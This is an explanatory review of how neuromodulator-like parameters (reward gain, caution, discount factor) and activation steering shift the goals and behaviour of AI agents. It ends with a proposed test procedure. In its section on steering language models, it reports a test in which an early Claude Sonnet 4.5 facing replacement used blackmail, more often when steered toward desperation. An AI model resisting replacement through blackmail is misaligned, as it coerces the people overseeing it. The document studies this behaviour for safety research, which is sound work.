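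Probably nothing in the brain changes one parameter alone. Mei and colleagues stress that several neuromodulators contribute to the same task and influence each other, and a drug such as methylphenidate raises both dopamine and noradrenaline. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) proposes that the brain keeps a few bundles of settings, each with its own preferences, habits and degree of consistency, and mixes them according to the situation it infers. If so, a drug that made a situation seem different would change preferences, habits and consistency together.

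It may also be impossible to tell from someone's choices which parameter has changed. In the gain model from the salt experiments, where $\kappa$ multiplies only the reward that a cue directly predicts, options rank by $\kappa r + \gamma V'$, which gives the same order as $r + (\gamma/\kappa)V'$. For that choice, doubling the gain is the same as halving the discount factor. If a drug raised the gain, making the nearest reward more attractive, an experimenter who fitted only a discount factor would report that the drug had made people impatient.

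## Retuning neuromodulator-like parameters in brain-like AI

Researchers have built a few artificial agents with parameters modelled on neuromodulators and recorded what happened when they changed the parameters. These agents are brain-like AI in the narrow sense that their design copies some functional part of the brain, such as a reward system with an adjustable gain. Most are small programs that play simple games, but they are useful because an experimenter can copy them, stop them from learning and reset them, which nobody can do with a patient.

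### A frozen game player and three numbers

In the best-known example, *Knobs of the Mind*, Fumarola and Ruan (2025) trained a network with 1.3 million weights for 50,000 episodes, froze the weights, and then tried to steer it with three numbers. In one game, the agent had to reach a pellet in a 20×20 maze with four ghosts. In another, it had to cross randomly generated rooms with lava and spikes.

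| Number | Range | Intended effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward gain (dopamine) | 0.5 to 2 | Multiplies the prediction error |
| Exploration (one serotonin receptor) | −2 to 2 | Makes the choice of action more random |
| Caution (another serotonin receptor) | 0 to 2 | Subtracts a penalty that grows near danger |

These ranges are wide. If the network scores one move 2 points above another, it picks the worse move less than once in a million times at the lowest exploration setting and 43% of the time at the highest. At the highest caution setting, a single step beside a ghost carries a penalty of 1.43, more than the pellet is worth.

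Fumarola and Ruan sampled 100 combinations of settings and ran 1,000 episodes with each. Settings that earned more reward also carried more risk. With all three numbers active, the agent averaged a reward of 0.87 out of 1 and a collision rate of 2.5%. Without the caution number, the collision rate rose to 11.7% and reward fell to 0.78. Without the reward gain, reward fell to 0.69 but the collision rate hardly changed.

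It isn't clear, however, how two of the numbers could affect a frozen network. The exploration number acts directly on the choice of action, but the formulas in the slides put the other two in the rule that updates the agent's value estimates, which stops running when the weights freeze. Amazon demonstrated the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, where Ruan, Fumarola and Torres claimed in *Knobs of the Mind* that the numbers could also steer a robot dog. The slides include no measurements for the robot.

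Fumarola and Ruan also wrote at least two papers called *Mood Manifolds*, which describe different experiments. In one, they trained a new agent from scratch for each of 36 combinations of settings. Quadrupling the reward gain raised the average score in the ghost maze from 134 to 155, and the project page, *Mood Swings*, reports that collisions rose from 2.1% to 4.2%. In the lava rooms, deaths tripled from 4.1% to 12.3%. These shifts were learned, because each agent has its own weights. The project page also describes an agent that became cautious when its settings changed mid-game, but the paper labels the traces for that test as illustrative.

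The reward-gain effect is surprisingly large. Multiplying every prediction error by four amounts to learning four times as fast, which shouldn't change what a fully trained agent prefers. Adam, the training method, also divides each update by the recent size of updates, so a constant multiplier should mostly cancel out. The training setup also caps the size of updates, which could account for some of the difference, but the result needs independent replication.

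### A network that reads the numbers

The other *Mood Manifolds* paper solves the problem of the frozen weights. Fumarola and Ruan trained one network that receives the three numbers as inputs, and varied them from episode to episode. After freezing the weights, they could still change the network's behaviour by changing those inputs. A comparison agent used the numbers only in its training rule, so changing them necessarily had no effect once its weights were frozen.

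In this version, one number multiplies reward and another multiplies the penalty for hazards. Their ratio is the number of ordinary pellets that count as much as one collision.

| Setting | Reward gain | Hazard gain | Price of a collision (pellets) | Score | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 167 | 5.8% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 141 | 2.4% |
| Both gains doubled | 2 | 2 | 1 | 158 | 1.6% |
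| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 2 | 132 | 0.9% |
| Very cautious | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 96 | 0.4% |

This is a value shift under the definition used for people, because the maze and the agent's information about it stay the same. It is also far larger than any shift a single dose has produced in volunteers. Levodopa lowered the price people put on a stranger's pain by about a fifth, while the trained range of the two gains covers a 360-fold difference in the rate at which the agent trades one outcome for another.

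The reward-seeking setting cuts the collision penalty to an eighth of its neutral value, yet collisions rise only from 2.4% to 5.8%. One likely reason is that a collision also ends the game, so even an agent that gives hazards almost no weight loses pellets by crashing. Someone who saw only these games would underestimate how much the weighting had changed. The full effect would appear only if the agent could cause harm and keep collecting reward.

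Doubling both gains should hardly matter, because a collision still cancels out the reward from one pellet, but the score rose by 12% and collisions fell by a third. The temperature, the paper's third parameter, also differed slightly between the two settings, but the more likely cause is that the network only approximates the best policy and does so better at some settings than at others.

The agent performed poorly at three kinds of extreme settings. High temperature made it dither in narrow passages that needed an exact sequence of moves. A very high hazard gain could make it freeze, because it expected danger almost everywhere. A high reward gain with a low hazard gain led it to take dangerous shortcuts. Between these extremes the agent behaved predictably. At 96 settings other than the named ones used in training, its results were within about 5% (on a normalised scale) of an estimate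 from neighbouring settings.

Fumarola and Ruan also changed the numbers during a game. When the agent's own estimate of danger crossed a threshold, a controller moved it from the reward-seeking setting to a cautious one over ten steps. The chance of a collision after the alarm fell from 6.1% to 1.7%. They did not report switching back, but because the weights are frozen, restoring the original numbers would restore the original action probabilities in any given situation.

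### Agents that set their own parameters

In other agents, the program adjusts the parameters itself. Lee and colleagues train several copies of a learner on the same task and compare them. Disagreement between copies, $E$, signals that the agent doesn't yet understand its situation. The ordinary spread of rewards, $A$, signals luck. The learning rate and inverse temperature are then

$$\alpha = \frac{E}{E + A} \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\bar{E}}$$

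where $\bar{E}$ is the average disagreement across actions. Suppose $E$ is 1 for every action and $A$ is 3. The learning rate is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 1, so the agent picks an option that is 5 points worse 0.7% of the time. If the payoffs suddenly change and $E$ rises to 9, the learning rate becomes 0.75 and $\beta$ falls to 0.11. The agent then picks the worse option 36% of the time until the copies agree again.

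Lee and colleagues tested this on a choice among several options whose payoffs changed from time to time. Because the task had only one kind of reward, it could show whether the agent adapted well but not whether it had come to pursue something else. An agent choosing between two kinds of reward might settle on a different one after each period of confusion, but nobody has tested this.

In *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* (2018), a second network learns to produce the modulating signal. In one task, the signal combined information about the current task and the agent's current situation, and was hard to interpret. An engineer could not assume that raising such a signal meant "more reward" or "more caution".

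A component named after a neuromodulator may have no effect on the system that contains it. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for programs built on language models, with an engine whose four channels are named after dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Each channel has a background level and five-minute bursts, and dopamine and serotonin oppose each other. The engine calculates a learning rate and three other settings, but no part of the working system uses them. Bering tested the engine's contribution with a simulated stand-in. His main benchmark tested a much simpler retrieval program, which answered 47.7% of questions about past conversations correctly, close to the scores of two rival systems. Neither the design nor the tests show how neuromodulator-like parameters might change an AI's goals.

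### Putting the parameter back after learning

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) is the closest test of whether a shift outlasts its cause. Prasad trained agents in small grid worlds and changed either one term of the reward or the discount factor, in four graded doses. He named the results after psychiatric disorders, though he stresses that these are analogies. He then continued training the agents from the highest dose, with the change either kept or removed.

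| Change during training | What Prasad measured | Change kept | Change removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus for visiting a "drug" tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for rechecking a place | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Penalty when no threat is in view | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Cost for each step forward | Share of moves that go forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Penalty when a threat is in view | Choice of the richer, riskier goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
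| Shock on the short route | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Lower discount factor | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The first three behaviours disappeared and the others mostly persisted. For example, normally trained agents chose the riskier goal 73% of the time, so a recovery to 20% is small. Prasad's explanation is that an agent which has learned to avoid something never finds out that it is now safe. An agent that keeps visiting the drug tile learns that it is no longer rewarding, and the value it assigns to the tile falls. A gambler who stops taking the drug but also avoids the casino keeps his inflated estimate of gambling's value for the same reason.

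Rewarding the avoidant agents for taking the feared route did not help, because they never took it. Prasad instead penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. The agents then came to choose the feared route between 90% and 93% of the time, and kept doing so afterwards.

The discount-factor result is the most relevant to neuromodulators, but also the weakest. The near reward was worth 0.5 and the later one 1, and agents should prefer the later reward only when their discount factor is above about 0.89. After the normal value was restored, agents never went back to choosing the later reward within the extra training. But ordinary agents had taken the near reward 46% of the time, so the task separated patient from impatient agents poorly. Each comparison is also based on only five runs, and longer training might have reversed more of the changes.

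Some shifts were abrupt. The agent spent 2%, 0%, 50% and 76% of its time on the drug tile at the four doses. Tests at only the two lower doses would have suggested that the agent was immune.

### Steering language models

Language models have nothing like a neuromodulator, but researchers can change a model's behaviour while it runs, using a method called steering. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers take the difference between the model's activations when it shows some trait and when it doesn't, then add a multiple of that difference to its activations as it writes.

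In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for malice, flattery and the invention of facts in the activations of two models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training a model further on flawed data moved its activations along these directions, and larger movements went with larger increases in the trait (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97). In 2026, researchers at Anthropic found similar directions for emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test scenario where the model faced replacement, an early version used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the direction for desperation raised this to 72%.

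This small intervention causes large shifts in behaviour without changing the model's weights. But the added direction represents something specific, such as malice, whereas dopamine amplifies whatever the brain is already responding to. A closer counterpart to dopamine would be a single number that scaled many of the model's internal signals at once.

Chen's team also found that steering a model during training can have the opposite effect once the steering stops. When they added the malice direction while training a model on flawed data, the model was less malicious after they removed it. The added direction already supplied the trait, so training built less of it into the weights. A brain can adapt similarly to constant stimulation by reducing its receptors. Engineers therefore can't assume that a temporary shift during training will produce a lasting one in the same direction.

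Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, point out that a model may represent emotions internally but still be unable to learn from them as people do. A person embarrassed by a mistake avoids repeating it, while a model that apologises for one keeps the same weights. Zador and colleagues recommend that future AI learn continuously under neuromodulatory control. If engineers do this, temporary changes in neuromodulator-like parameters could become lasting through learning.

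### The steering part of a brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the word "steering" differently. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, about 96% of its volume, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts out knowing almost nothing and acquires knowledge and plans through experience. The steering subsystem is largely innate and supplies the rewards, for instance by making sweet food good and pain bad. In a brain-like AI, programmers would write the steering subsystem, and Byrnes mainly asks what reward would lead the AI to learn acceptable goals.

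A change in dopamine tone doesn't clearly belong to either the steering subsystem or the learning subsystem. It could make the steering subsystem give larger rewards, as hunger does for food. It could distort the prediction error on its way to the learning subsystem, as pramipexole may do by hiding dopamine dips. Or it could change how strongly learned values drive a choice, as happened in the rats that suddenly sought out salt. Programmers could therefore write the right reward and still get the wrong goals. For example, a 5% weaker response to losses is enough to make the roulette player overvalue his bet, even if the reward is correct.

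Serotonin is a harder case. If Doya is right that it sets the discount factor, it helps determine what an agent pursues, so it is more than a technical setting like learning speed. The evidence on serotonin and patience is too inconsistent to settle the question for brains. That may not matter for AI, since an agent that learns from future rewards needs some way to weigh delay, whether or not it is modeled on serotonin.

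Another proposal, listed in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), is to infer the brain's reward functions from data and give them to AI. Neuromodulatory tone would complicate this too. The choices of a person on levodopa reflect both their rewards and their medication, and different combinations of reward and discounting can produce the same choices. Researchers would need to observe people at more than one dopamine level to separate the two.

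### Drugs for emulated brains

An emulated brain would be a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests adjusting the motivations of emulations with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He expects this to be easier than giving drugs to people, because experimenters could run controlled tests and reach any part of the brain directly. He warns that this research would raise ethical problems much like those of experiments on humans.

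The clinical evidence partly supports this. If the overdose hypothesis is right, pramipexole causes gambling because a tablet can't reach the dorsal striatum without also reaching the ventral striatum. A digital drug could act on the dorsal striatum alone. Because the same dose can have opposite effects in different people, experimenters could also test each dose on a copy of the emulation that will receive it. But the copy may object, and if emulations have experiences, the experimenters would be testing drugs on a conscious being.

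Neuromodulators are also among the harder things to emulate. Zador and colleagues note that researchers have mapped every connection in a fruit fly's brain, but a wiring map doesn't record how much dopamine surrounds each cell or which receptors the cell has. Barry Bentley and colleagues showed in 2016 that in the roundworm *C. elegans*, many cells with receptors for neuromodulators receive no direct connection from the cells that release them. The best-known simulation built on the fly's wiring, by Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), leaves out the slower effects of neuromodulators. The 2008 roadmap to brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom includes neuromodulation only at a level more detailed than simulating neurons' spikes.

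Mineault and colleagues think simulations with full biological detail are probably many years away, and they warn that a copy that gets physical details wrong can behave in unintended ways. An emulation whose dopamine tone was slightly off would in effect be on a drug from the start. The only undrugged version to compare it with would be the original person, whose choices its makers would need to have recorded beforehand.

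### A test procedure

The human studies suggest a procedure for checking whether retuning a parameter has changed an agent's goals. Researchers have tried several of its steps on small agents but never the whole procedure.

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Record the agent's choices on a fixed set of options, including near-ties | In part. Prasad fixed his measures in advance, but didn't select near-ties |
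| 2. Change one parameter in small steps with learning switched off, and retest at once | Yes, by Fumarola and Ruan, with the network that reads the numbers |
| 3. Let the agent learn at the new setting, and retest | Yes, by Prasad |
| 4. Restore the setting and retest before any further learning | Not for a parameter that affects both learning and choice |
| 5. Let the agent learn at the restored setting, and retest | Yes, by Prasad |
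| 6. Judge by choices and not by the agent's own account | An inference from patients |

The set should include near-ties because they flip first, as the threshold calculations show. One of Prasad's tests, a three-dimensional version of his task, lacked them. Agents already avoided the threat completely before he changed anything, so the threat penalty had no visible effect at any dose. He rightly reports this as a limit of the test, not as evidence that the agents were unaffected.

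Testing choices between options that an agent values almost equally also takes many trials. To detect a change from 50% to 60% in how often the agent picks an option, an experimenter needs about 385 choices at each setting (for the usual 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level). Checking that a serious mistake is rare takes more. If the agent makes no such mistake in 3,000 independent trials, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its rate is below one in 1,000. Few volunteers would complete that many trials, but a program can run them in minutes.

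The experiments that separated learning from choosing in Parkinson's patients had to compare different people or different days. An experimenter can train one copy of a program at the normal setting and an identical copy at the altered one, then test both copies at both settings. None of the studies above did this. In Prasad's experiments the altered terms acted only through learning, and in Fumarola and Ruan's the frozen agent couldn't learn.

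Changing one parameter at a time makes the cause of a shift clear, but it can miss the effects of combinations. When Prasad penalised agents for staying away from threats, 70% to 82% of them died in the lava. When he also lowered their discount factor, none did, apparently because reaching the lava required more planning ahead than an impatient agent would do. Two other changes could as easily be harmless separately but dangerous together. With four parameters and ten settings each, testing them singly takes 40 runs, testing every pair takes 600 and testing every combination takes 10,000. Testing every pair seems a sensible minimum for an agent that can do serious damage.

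The last step matters because many patients saw nothing wrong with their behaviour while they were on the drug. A language model could fluently justify a shifted choice, since it has learned from people who justify theirs. Fumarola and Ruan's game-playing agent also relied on something like a self-report. It switched to caution when its own estimate of danger set off an alarm, and the network makes that estimate with the same three numbers as inputs. At a setting far outside its training, the estimate could fail along with the behaviour it was meant to correct, so the alarm should come from a separate program that the parameters don't affect.
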